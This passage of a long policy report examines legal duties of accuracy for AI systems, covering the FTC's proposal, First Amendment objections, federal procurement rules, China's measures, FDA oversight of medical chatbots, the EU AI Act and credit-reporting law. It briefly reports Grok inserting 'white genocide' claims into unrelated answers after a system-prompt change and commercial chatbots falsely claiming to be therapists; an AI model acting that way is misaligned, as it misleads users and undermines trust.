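Critics also object to the idea of steering itself. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF point out that a model is unsuitable for many useful tasks after its first round of training, and that developers have to choose which answers to reward before it becomes a usable assistant. There is therefore no unaltered, truthful version from which a company could depart. The groups are right about the technology, but their argument only partly answers the FTC, which can compare a company's design with what the company told its users without needing an unaltered model.

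### The First Amendment and the regulator as judge of truth

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from restricting speech because of its content, with limited exceptions. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF argue that the FTC's proposal does this. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media platforms' choices about which posts to display, and how, as protected expression. The groups see the choices behind a model's answers the same way. An official cannot decide whether an answer is accurate without examining its content. The groups also say the FTC has taken one side of a political argument by naming "equity" and the correction of "historical injustices" as suspect goals.

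The Supreme Court has not decided whether a language model's output is protected speech. In *Moody*, Justice Barrett wondered whether a company that hands decisions to an AI tool is still making an expressive choice. This doubt helps the FTC least in the cases it cares about most, such as when a developer deliberately trains a model to present history in a certain way, because the human choice is easy to identify. A developer would find it harder to defend a hallucinated court case as its own expression, since nobody chose it, although users have a separate right to receive information.

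False speech does not automatically lose constitutional protection either. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and the plurality rejected a general government power to punish falsehoods to promote truthful discourse. The three groups ask readers to imagine the FTC's policy applied to newspapers. In their example, an agency would declare that readers expect the truth, then require any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim to change its editing or print a permanent disclaimer. They add that a future FTC could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines.

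As Arnold & Porter anticipate, the FTC would probably reply that it is pursuing misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. Moriarty similarly reads the proposal's legal analysis as concerning statements about AI models, so a company remains free to build a chatbot with a political slant if it does not represent otherwise. A newspaper that falsely advertised that no sponsor ever saw its articles before publication could likewise face a deception claim without any official judging the articles. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) also defends part of the proposal, arguing that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know when its designers had materially different aims. But Sayyed finds that other parts depart significantly from the FTC's usual analysis.

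The reply works well when a company has made an express promise. It is weaker when the only promise is one the FTC infers from the sale of a chatbot, because the agency then decides both what the company promised and which answers break that promise.

The disclaimer raises a separate problem. The government can require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they sell. A statement that a company has put ideology ahead of accuracy is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial, since the company may believe its version is accurate. The three groups think that a duty to publish existing system prompts would have a better chance in court because it would not make anyone state a belief. The America First Policy Institute's *AI Transparency*, written from the other side of the political argument, also calls for disclosure of the values and goals that developers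 build into their systems. It accepts that there is no objective benchmark for measuring bias on political questions, but disclosure does not require one.

The ACLU (2026) notes that the Constitution protects some uses of generative AI models as speech but not others. A chatbot's essay on immigration has a much stronger claim to protection than a score that an employer uses to reject a job applicant.

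### Can a policy statement override state law?

Valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, an effect called preemption. The FTC Act does not expressly preempt state AI laws, so the FTC has to show a conflict. One kind of conflict is when a company cannot obey both laws. Moriarty points out that the FTC's own disclosure option rules this out, because a company could alter its output as the state required and tell its users. The FTC's remaining argument is that a state law is an obstacle to Congress's purposes, but its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called obstacle preemption "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general.

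Colorado's law is a poor example of a conflict. The state has replaced the version that the executive order criticised, and the new one takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. It requires developers to supply documentation and deployers to notify the people affected, and it sets out how they share fault when someone sues under existing discrimination law. It does not require anyone to be given a false answer. The FTC is concerned that a developer will change its outputs to avoid liability for a customer's discrimination, and Arnold & Porter suggest that the agency could call such changes hard to disclose fully. That is possible, but adjusting a tool's scores for job applicants might also correct a bias in the data and make the scores more accurate.

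The privacy group EPIC argues in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that consumers expect companies to obey state law, so a company cannot deceive them by obeying it. EPIC also cites a poll in which 75% of respondents supported making companies prove that AI used for jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate. The poll shows what people want the law to be, which is weaker evidence of what they expect from a product today.

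EPIC's objection to the FTC's authority is stronger. Congress has considered blocking state AI laws and declined. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a bill. An agency cannot block them with a policy statement, which does not have the force of law. In 2010, a federal appeals court wrote that "[p]olicy statements are just that—statements of policy" and threw out an order in which the Federal Communications Commission had tried to enforce its policy statement on internet freedom against the cable company Comcast.

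Some critics share the administration's dislike of state AI laws. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agrees in its *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) that a patchwork of state rules would burden developers, citing a count of more than 1,800 pending AI-related laws. It wants Congress to write a national framework and the FTC to confine itself to state restraints on interstate commerce. But it opposes any federal effort to identify outputs distorted by hidden ideology, calling this "algorithmic speech-policing".

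The proposal can still influence companies without binding them, because an FTC investigation is expensive even for a company that would win in court. The law firm BCLP's post *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) already advises clients to review their AI tools and disclosures. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF also doubt that the agency would treat all companies alike. They cite an episode in which Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. The groups think the episode closely matches the harm the FTC describes, yet the agency took no action.

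### When the government is the customer

The government has more freedom to set conditions for what it buys. Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", signed in July 2025, sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must be truthful when a user wants factual information or analysis. It must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

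The truth-seeking principle applies directly to answers, but it is less strict in practice than its wording, under which an honest mistake would be a breach. The order directed the White House budget office to allow for technical limitations when writing guidance for agencies. The resulting guidance, memorandum M-26-04 of December 2025, relies mainly on contract terms and documents. Agencies are to obtain a vendor's acceptable use policy, technical summaries of the model and guidance for users, and to make sure users can report answers that violate the principles. The memorandum sets no maximum error rate. The order still gives the principles some force, because a vendor that breaches its contract and does not fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay the cost of removing its system.

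Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF accept that these conditions may well be lawful, since the government can generally decide which speech it pays for. They object that the FTC would extend similar ideas to products the government does not buy.

### China's retreat from "true and accurate"

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023. They required generated content to be true and accurate, and required providers to take steps against false information. No provider of a general chatbot could have met that standard, because a single invented date would have violated it.

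The final version, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, took effect on August 15, 2023. It requires providers to take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to improve the accuracy and reliability of generated content. The regulators also softened the rule on training data. The draft required providers to guarantee that the data were true and accurate, while the final text requires them to take measures to improve the data's truth and accuracy. A provider can therefore comply even if its chatbot still makes mistakes, as long as it has done enough to reduce them, though the regulation does not specify how much is enough.

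The regulators also have aims other than truth. The same measures require content to uphold "core socialist values" and ban several kinds of political content. A chatbot that accurately described the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square would put its provider in far more danger than one that misdated a Tang dynasty poem.

### Careless speech

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell of the University of Oxford argue for a broader duty in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024). They are concerned with the ordinary errors that the FTC would not pursue. They use the term "careless speech" for answers that sound plausible, helpful and confident but contain factual mistakes, misleading references or biased information. Unlike disinformation, careless speech does not require an intent to deceive.

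The harm they describe builds up slowly. One student who learns a wrong date from a chatbot has lost very little and will not sue anyone. But if millions of people pick up small errors, and some repeat them in essays and web pages that later models learn from, shared knowledge gets worse. The argument is plausible but mainly a prediction. Nobody has measured how much of this damage chatbots have done, or compared it with the errors they help people correct.

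Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell find only limited duties to tell the truth in EU law, and these are tied to particular sectors. Product liability law compensates people for harms such as injury and damaged property, so it does not cover a gradual decline in public knowledge. The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, deals largely with illegal content and broad social risks, and a false sentence about the history of chemistry is legal. The AI Act's accuracy article covers only systems that the act classes as high-risk. The researchers also examined a proposed directive on AI liability, which the European Commission withdrew in 2025.

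Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell propose a legal duty for providers of both specialised and general-purpose language models to reduce careless speech and bring their models closer to the truth through open, democratic processes. They cite as precedents the duties of scientists, teachers, archives and libraries, and a German case in which a court held that Google could be liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. Like China's final measures, the duty would require providers to try to prevent false answers, since no provider can eliminate them. In the United States, it would face the full First Amendment objection, because a regulator enforcing it could not claim to be policing only advertising.

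### Contested questions and fiction

Any legal duty to be truthful requires someone to settle disputed facts, and official bodies can disagree. The World Health Organization's vaccine safety committee reviewed 31 primary studies and five meta-analyses and concluded that the evidence shows vaccines do not cause autism. As Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF point out, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now calls that conclusion "not an evidence-based claim". The evidence supports the WHO committee, so a US agency that applied the truth-seeking principle according to its own government's position could mark the better answer as false.

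The democratic processes that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommend might not prevent this, because a majority can be wrong about a fact. These processes seem better suited to deciding which kinds of sources a model should rely on and how it should present disagreement among experts.

Some questions have no true answer to enforce. Whether a country should admit more immigrants depends partly on facts about wages and crime and partly on what people value. A chatbot could satisfy a rule that requires only truth by listing ten true facts that all favour one side. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* proposes a different test for controversial topics, in which as many people as possible on each side should agree that the answer fairly includes their perspective. Surveys could measure that agreement, which is an advantage. But on whether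 vaccines cause autism, the test would reward a chatbot for being generous to a false belief, so someone first has to decide which questions are factual.

Fiction poses less of a problem for most of these rules. The FTC judges a system by what its user wants, and a user who asks for a story about a city on the Moon wants false sentences. The truth-seeking principle covers only requests for factual information or analysis, and China's final measures take account of the type of service. China's draft had no such limit, so read literally it would have barred AI systems from generating fiction.

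A rule that demands truthful answers is hard to apply when a user's purpose is unclear. If a model invents a line about liberty for Abraham Lincoln, it has given a false answer to a student who asked for a Lincoln quotation, but not to a novelist who asked for something Lincoln might have said.

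## Medical devices and high-risk systems, where accuracy is judged for a stated use

Medical device law avoids much of the doubt about a user's purpose, because a maker must state what its product is for before selling it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then judges whether the product works well enough for that purpose. A program that finds collapsed lungs on X-rays can reach the market even if it cannot find a broken rib, as long as its maker offers it only for finding collapsed lungs. The European Union's AI Act applies a similar idea to a wider range of systems, including software that ranks job applicants.

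### How a stated purpose makes software a device

US law defines a medical device by what it is for. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes the main test, which covers any product "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in curing, treating or preventing disease. A program that measures dark spots in photographs is therefore a device if its maker sells it for detecting skin cancer, but not if the maker sells it for grading bananas.

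The FDA determines a product's intended use from the maker's labels, advertisements and statements, as well as the product's design and the circumstances of its sale. A "not for medical use" label would offer little protection to a company whose advertisements showed patients using the product to check their moles.

The intended use also determines what the company has to prove. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most moderate-risk devices go through the 510(k) process, in which the company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not make the new product less safe or effective. A novel device of low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route. For the highest-risk devices, the company must give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, usually with clinical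 studies. FDA regulations set no general accuracy rate, and they define effectiveness as clinically significant results in a significant portion of the target population when people use the device as intended.

### Why most positive results from a good test can be wrong

To test a diagnostic device, researchers compare its answers with a reference standard, an independent answer such as a biopsy result. For a device that answers yes or no, they usually calculate four rates:

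- Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test correctly flags.
- Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test correctly clears.
- Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct.
- Negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct.

Suppose 10,000 people take a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 1% of them have the disease.

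| Test result | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Negative | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 positive results are correct, so the positive predictive value is about 8%. Healthy people outnumber ill people 99 to 1, so a 10% error rate among the healthy produces far more false positives than there are ill people. The negative predictive value is about 99.9%.

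If a specialist clinic used the same test on 10,000 patients, 30% of whom had the disease, it would get 2,700 true positives and 700 false ones. A positive result would be right about 79% of the time. A company's statement of intended use has to say who the test is for, and this example shows why the FDA cares about that information.

The problem doesn't show up in overall accuracy. The test gives the right answer to 9,000 of the first 10,000 people, or 90%, but a program that told everyone they were healthy would be right for 99% of them without finding anyone who was ill.

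The rates are also estimates, so companies report them with a confidence interval. A 95% interval is calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. If a test finds 90 of 100 ill people, the interval for its sensitivity runs from about 83% to 94%. If it finds 900 of 1,000, the interval narrows to about 88% to 92%. At 1% prevalence, finding 1,000 ill people would mean enrolling about 100,000 volunteers, so researchers often recruit extra patients known to have the disease. This need not distort sensitivity or specificity if those patients resemble the ones doctors will see, but the share of positive results that are correct will be much higher in the study than in practice.

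### A numerical tolerance for glucose meters

A device that measures something needs a different standard, because nearly every reading is slightly off. The FDA's current guidance on home blood glucose meters, issued in 2020, recommends that 95% of readings fall within 15% of a laboratory's value and 99% within 20%, across the meter's whole range. If a person's true level is 100 mg/dL, the meter should usually show between 85 and 115, and nearly always between 80 and 120. The FDA recommends testing this with at least 350 ordinary users, since a meter that is accurate when a technician uses it may be inaccurate when people use it at home.

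For meters that hospital staff use on patients, the FDA recommends tighter limits. At 75 mg/dL and above, 95% of readings should be accurate to within 12% and 98% to within 15%. Both kinds of meter measure blood sugar, but hospital patients are often sicker and a wrong reading can harm them more.

This works because the size of a glucose error can be measured. Everyone can agree on how small a mistake it is to report 103 instead of 100. Free text has no comparable scale. "Take 10 units of insulin" and "take 100 units of insulin" differ by one character, but confusing them could kill someone. An answer in which every sentence is true can also be dangerous if it leaves out a warning.

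### The FDA's first attempts at generative devices

The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, according to MedTech Dive. A model's size or breadth need not make its accuracy hard to judge. In September 2026, DeepHealth received clearance for chest X-ray software built on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The software detects and locates suspected abnormalities, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). Testers can compare the locations it identifies on an image with those that radiologists have marked.

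In January 2025 the FDA published a draft guidance for AI devices in general, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which describes what companies should submit about the design, development and performance of their software. Mondaq's *FDA Releases New Draft Guidance on Use of AI* says the draft emphasizes collecting data from different demographic groups, to make sure that a device is safe and effective for its intended use in all of them. According to Cardiac Interventions Today's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance for Development of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the FDA specifically asked commenters whether the recommendations dealt adequately with generative AI.

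The agency had already raised that problem with its Digital Health Advisory Committee in November 2024. These devices may accept open-ended inputs, perform several tasks and give variable outputs, which makes it harder to know where a device's intended use ends. For instance, a patient could ask a chatbot offered for explaining asthma inhalers about chest pain, and it would probably answer.

The committee's second meeting on the subject, in November 2025, covered mental health devices. MedTech Dive reports that experts there worried about people turning to unregulated chatbots for support. They heard that nearly a quarter of language model users in one survey had used a model for mental health, and that some commercial chatbots falsely claimed to be therapists.

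On January 7, 2026, the FDA withdrew its older guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, as JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports. Companies still have a statutory duty to show safety and effectiveness, but they now have less advice on how to do so.

### UpDoc, a chatbot around a calculator

UpDoc, a prescription app for adults with type 2 diabetes, is the closest thing to an authorised generative device. The FDA cleared it in December 2025, and its maker describes it as the first software device with a patient-facing language model to get clearance, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*. Patients tell the app about their blood sugar, meals and symptoms by voice or chat, and receive instructions on how much insulin to take.

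A doctor or other health professional enters a treatment plan with the starting dose, the maximum dose, the target blood sugar and the rules for changing the dose. The software then computes each instruction from that plan, so the language model does not decide the dose. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan does not mention, the app locks and tells them to seek medical attention.

This design let the FDA treat UpDoc as equivalent to d-Nav, an existing insulin calculator into which patients type their readings. The summary attached to the clearance letter (FDA, 2025) lists software tests, cybersecurity tests and tests of whether people could use the app safely. No clinical testing took place. The FDA also approved in advance a list of changes, such as adding languages, that UpDoc may make without a new application. Each of these changes must keep the "deterministic insulin dosing logic"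 and produce no wrong unit conversions, according to the *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*.

Accuracy is easy to specify here because anyone can work out the correct dose from the plan. The conversation is harder to assess, and the FDA's summaries include no error rate for it. If the app transcribed "118" as "180", it would calculate the dose correctly but from the wrong blood sugar reading. Usability tests with representative patients would probably expose a common misunderstanding of this kind, but ruling out a rare one would take thousands of checks, as with Pieces's summaries.

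It is unclear whether UpDoc counts as a generative device. In the months after its clearance became public, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI-enabled device. The agency has defined such a device as one in which generative methods are "integral to the device's output or functionality". Perhaps officials consider the calculation integral and the conversation a way of entering data. The clearance letter and its summary describe voice and chat interfaces but do not name a language model.

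More open-ended products are on the way. In late November 2026, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced that the FDA had granted this status to software that drafts radiology reports. The designation gives a company more contact with FDA reviewers and priority in the review queue, but not permission to sell. The FDA has also admitted Limbic, whose AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone, to a pilot programme that lets companies collect data from real patients without first obtaining authorisation.

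### Examining a device as medicine examines doctors

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not draft guidance, and the FDA has not said whether its current legal powers would cover the ideas in it. Covington warns in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could take months or years.

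The FDA proposes to place each function of a device on a grid and require more evidence as the risk rises. One axis runs from giving information, through directing someone's actions, to acting without supervision. The other is how badly a wrong output could hurt someone. Advice on using hydrocortisone for poison ivy would rank low, while advice on adjusting insulin or going to hospital with chest pain would rank high. Functions for patients may rank higher than the same functions for doctors because patients may not recognise an error.

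The FDA modelled the testing on the licensing of doctors. Examiners cannot test a medical student on every patient the student will ever meet, so they test a range of skills, supervise the new doctor and keep checking afterwards. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten areas that the FDA would test in a similar way, including recognising emergencies, refusing requests outside the device's scope, getting dose calculations right, giving consistent answers to reworded questions and performing equally well for different groups of patients. The manufacturer would have to test the finished product, because a score for the underlying model does not show how the product behaves with its own instructions, search tools and screens.

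Part of this can use the older statistics. Testers can reduce a long answer to whether it told the user to seek emergency care, then compare that with what doctors think the user needed. The FDA would count both missed emergencies and needless referrals, so a chatbot could not pass by sending everyone to hospital. If 1% of people asking about headaches had an emergency, a chatbot with 90% sensitivity and specificity would send 1,080 of every 10,000 to hospital, 990 of them needlessly.

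The rest of the answer needs another reference standard. For outputs with no single correct version, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". The two comparisons could give quite different results. If most doctors forget to mention a drug interaction, a device that omits it could match the median clinician, while a panel with time to discuss the case might mark the answer as wrong. Digital Health Insights also describes what "good enough" means as an unsolved problem when human clinicians do not face a strict limit on mistakes either.

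A device would then go through some form of clinical confirmation. The least demanding form is to test it on past patients' data. Another is a shadow deployment, in which the device produces answers during real care but nobody treating the patient sees them. Companies could also use trained actors as patients, have clinicians judge real cases, or run a prospective study in which the device affects patients' care. The FDA does not expect to need a prospective study for every device.

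The most contentious idea the FDA is considering is whether to accept more uncertainty before a device reaches the market if its maker monitors it closely afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions for AI companies, strongly supports this. It argues that a pre-launch study covers one version of the product in one group of patients, and that monitoring catches failures nobody predicted. The argument is reasonable for software whose underlying model may change without the device maker's involvement, but monitoring finds errors after they have reached patients. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards were still looser than they should be.

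By the end of the comment period in October, the FDA had received hundreds of responses from patients, health care providers and companies, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supported the two-axis grid but asked the agency to refine it.

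### Marking a free-text medical answer

*Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) groups the available methods into benchmarks, human evaluation and evaluation by another model. OpenAI combined all three in HealthBench (Arora et al., May 2025), which contains 5,000 conversations about health, some with ordinary users and some with professionals. A group of 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries wrote marking criteria for each conversation, 48,562 criteria in total.

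Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. If a user has found a neighbour unconscious, for example, an answer can earn points for telling the user to call an ambulance and lose points for unsafe advice. A language model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria the answer meets. The answer's score is the points it earned divided by the maximum possible. OpenAI's o3 scored 60% and its older GPT-4o scored 32%. Current models are much newer and would probably do better.

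The physicians set the criteria but did not mark every answer, so the results depend on whether GPT-4.1 applied the criteria as they would have. The researchers tested this on a smaller set of criteria that physicians had also marked by hand. The model agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, which is encouraging but also shows that doctors do not always agree on how to mark free-text answers.

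An answer can lose points on HealthBench for omitting a useful question, being hard to understand or recommending something harmful, so a score of 60% does not mean that 40% of the answers were false. Two answers with the same score can carry very different risks, and a regulator would want the dangerous errors counted separately. HealthBench works well for comparing models, but it would be weaker evidence that a model is safe enough for a particular medical use.

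It also does not test what people do with an answer. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) tested this by giving 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations for which doctors had agreed on the relevant conditions and the right level of care. Working alone, the language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group who used whatever source they preferred. Users sometimes left out important details or did not take up a correct suggestion. The models tested are old, and newer ones may ask better questions. Still, the result supports the FDA's plan to examine the finished product in realistic use, because a test of the model alone would have missed most of the failures.

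### Why a general chatbot can stay outside device law

Since 2016, Congress has exempted some decision support software for health professionals from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions. It must not process medical images or certain signals (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). It must also display or analyse medical information, support a professional's decision, and let the professional check the basis for a recommendation without relying primarily on the software (Haynes Boone, *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, 2026).

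In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its reading of these conditions. It had objected to software that gave only one recommendation. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency will generally not enforce device rules against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the product meets the other conditions. A chatbot that helps doctors choose an antibiotic and shows the guideline behind its answer may therefore need no FDA review.

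This exception does not cover a chatbot for the public, because software that supports decisions by patients and caregivers is generally a device. A general chatbot still falls outside the law because its maker does not offer it for diagnosis or treatment. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it let users connect their medical records but stated that the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. A separate exception covers general wellness products. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* advises their makers to avoid claims that imply diagnosis or treatment. The glucose sensor company Dexcom, for example, added generative wellness advice to its over-the-counter products in 2024 and said it did not need the FDA's permission.

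There are good arguments for not regulating general chatbots as medical devices. People look up symptoms in encyclopaedias and search engines, and nobody asks the FDA to approve those. A chatbot that answers questions about tax, cooking and rashes has no single intended use to test, and its developer may replace the model several times a year. If every medical answer required authorisation, developers might block all medical questions, which would hurt people who cannot easily see a doctor. The Chamber of Commerce also insists that the FDA should not treat tools as devices if they fall outside the statutory definition, and an agency cannot extend its powers just because it is worried about a product.

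Unlike an encyclopaedia, a chatbot asks about the user's own symptoms and can tell that person what to do. Developers know this and work on it. OpenAI, for example, built HealthBench to improve its models' medical answers, and in August 2025 it promoted GPT-5 as its best model yet for health questions. This is at least some evidence of intended use. The current line also gives companies a poor incentive. A small company that tests its symptom checker thoroughly and advertises it for that purpose faces FDA review, while a much larger one can answer the same questions without review if it adds a disclaimer.

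Owens considers commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

A narrower approach would regulate particular functions instead of the whole chatbot. Device law would cover telling a named patient to change tonight's insulin dose, but could exclude explaining what insulin does. The FDA's discussion paper offers some support for this, because the agency would judge how directive an answer is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make it mere information. But Covington points out that the FDA has not said which generative functions are devices. Until it does, people injured by a chatbot's advice will mostly have to rely on the courts.

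### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The act sets no percentage. The appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and on what current technology can achieve, so it can be very different for a tool that sorts job applications and one that detects strokes.

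Providers must also declare the level of accuracy, and the metrics they used to measure it, in the instructions for use. This goes further than the FTC's order against Workado, which let the company keep its evidence in its own files. A hospital that buys a high-risk system can compare the declared figures with its own results. The instructions must also describe circumstances that could reduce accuracy, such as poor image quality.

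Article 15 covers only two groups of high-risk systems. The first is products that already need an independent safety assessment under EU law, including many medical devices, along with AI components that keep such products safe. The second is listed uses in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing. The act determines a system's intended purpose from the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents, much as US device law does. A general chatbot that its developer does not offer for any of these uses falls outside Article 15, even if some people use it to diagnose themselves. The act regulates general-purpose models separately, but those rules contain no comparable duty of accuracy.

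A recruitment firm that deploys a general chatbot to rank applicants can become the legal provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to measure and declare the accuracy of a model it did not train. The duty at least falls on a company that knows the purpose and can test the system on real job applications.

Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, criticise European regulators' reliance on accuracy. They argue that accuracy, as the term is used in law, often means agreement with a fixed set of correct answers, which misses faults such as flattery, oversimplification and a false impression of consensus. They also describe an "accuracy paradox", in which people trust a more accurate system so much that they stop checking it. This is a good reason to add other safeguards but, as they recognise, a weak reason to accept less accuracy. The AI Act requires providers to make human supervisors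 aware of the risk of relying too much on a system.

Under the act's original timetable, Article 15 would have applied to the listed uses from August 2, 2026 and to medical devices and other regulated products from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest. The European Parliament and the member states' governments both backed making the later dates fixed in the first half of 2026. On that timetable, no provider has to comply with Article 15 yet. Article 15 may never apply directly to medical devices, because in December 2025 the Commission proposed moving them to a part of the act under which the AI requirements would be set through medical device law.

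The main reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their 2025 deadline, and that October they adopted faster procedures, aiming to finish the key standards by the end of 2026. The standards can specify how to measure and report accuracy, but for a system that writes free text, someone still has to decide which errors count and how many are acceptable for the stated purpose.

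## Credit reports and personal data, where accuracy means careful procedures and correction

Good results across many patients can satisfy a medical device regulator, but overall accuracy is little help to someone whose own credit report lists a stranger's debts. Laws on personal records therefore require companies to take care in advance and to give the person described a way to get mistakes corrected. The main US example is the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970, which covers reports that lenders, employers, insurers and landlords use to make decisions about people. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is much broader and can cover a chatbot's answer about almost anyone.

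### Reasonable procedures to reach "maximum possible accuracy"

The FCRA applies to consumer reporting agencies, including the three big credit bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) and firms that run background checks on tenants and job applicants. When an agency prepares a report, it must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" of the information about the person.

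This wording sets a very high goal but requires only reasonable efforts to reach it. A consumer who sues must show both that the report was wrong and that the agency's procedures were unreasonable. In *Podell v. Citicorp Diners Club* (1997), a federal appeals court ruled for an agency that had reported wrong information, because the agency had followed reasonable procedures. An agency with careless procedures also escapes liability under this provision if its report is accurate. Advertising law, by contrast, requires evidence even for a true claim.

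Courts decide what is reasonable by weighing the harm an error could cause against the cost of preventing it. TransUnion lost on this point in 2010, after telling a car dealer that a customer, Sandra Cortez, might be on a government list of drug traffickers and terrorists. The list contained a woman with a similar name but a different date of birth. TransUnion had Cortez's date of birth and did not compare the two, though the check would have cost almost nothing. An appeals court upheld the jury's finding that the company had broken the law wilfully.

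Fischer and Grant's *The truth about privacy* describes a later settlement in which TransUnion and a subsidiary paid $15 million over tenant-screening reports. Regulators alleged that the reports listed some eviction cases more than once, showed the amount a landlord had demanded as the "Judgment Amount", and included cases that courts had sealed. LexisNexis, which supplied TransUnion's eviction records, let people delete sealed records, but TransUnion had no procedure for removing the same records from its own reports.

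### True entries that mislead, and disputes about the law

Federal appeals courts generally treat an entry as inaccurate if it is patently incorrect, or if it is so misleading that it is likely to turn a lender or employer against the consumer. The second part of the test matters because agencies used to defend misleading entries as technically true. For example, a report might accurately state that a landlord sued a tenant for unpaid rent but omit that the judge dismissed the case, which would lead most landlords to the wrong conclusion.

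Courts have had more trouble with entries whose truth depends on a legal question. In *Mader v. Experian* (2023), a man argued that his bankruptcy had cancelled his student loan. Bankruptcy law on that type of loan was unsettled, and no court order had expressly cancelled the debt. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that Experian's listing of the loan was not "inaccurate" under the FCRA, because an agency could not check the debt's status without "bespoke attention and legal reasoning".

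Six months later, the same court explained the limits of this rule in *Sessa v. Trans Union, LLC*. Gia Sessa had leased a Subaru with an option to buy it for $19,444.07 when the lease ended. A credit union told TransUnion that she owed that amount as a final payment, and TransUnion listed it as a debt. The trial judge ruled for TransUnion, reasoning that the dispute was about what a contract meant and that an agency is liable only if its report doesn't match the information it received.

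The appeals court rejected both parts of this reasoning. It held that information can support a claim if its accuracy is "objectively and readily verifiable", even if checking it means applying a clear legal rule to known facts. Anyone who read Sessa's lease could see that she had an option to buy, and TransUnion's own lawyer conceded that nobody could have sued her for the money. The court sent the case back because the trial judge had not considered whether TransUnion's procedures were reasonable. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the *Mader* decision identified four other federal appeals courts with similar limits on claims that depend on unresolved legal questions.

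If the FCRA applied to a chatbot company, then under *Sessa* the company could not defend a false answer just by showing that the model had copied a web page correctly. But the test would exclude many of the things chatbots write about people, such as "has a reputation for being difficult", because they are harder to verify than a date of birth or a criminal conviction.

### How a dispute works

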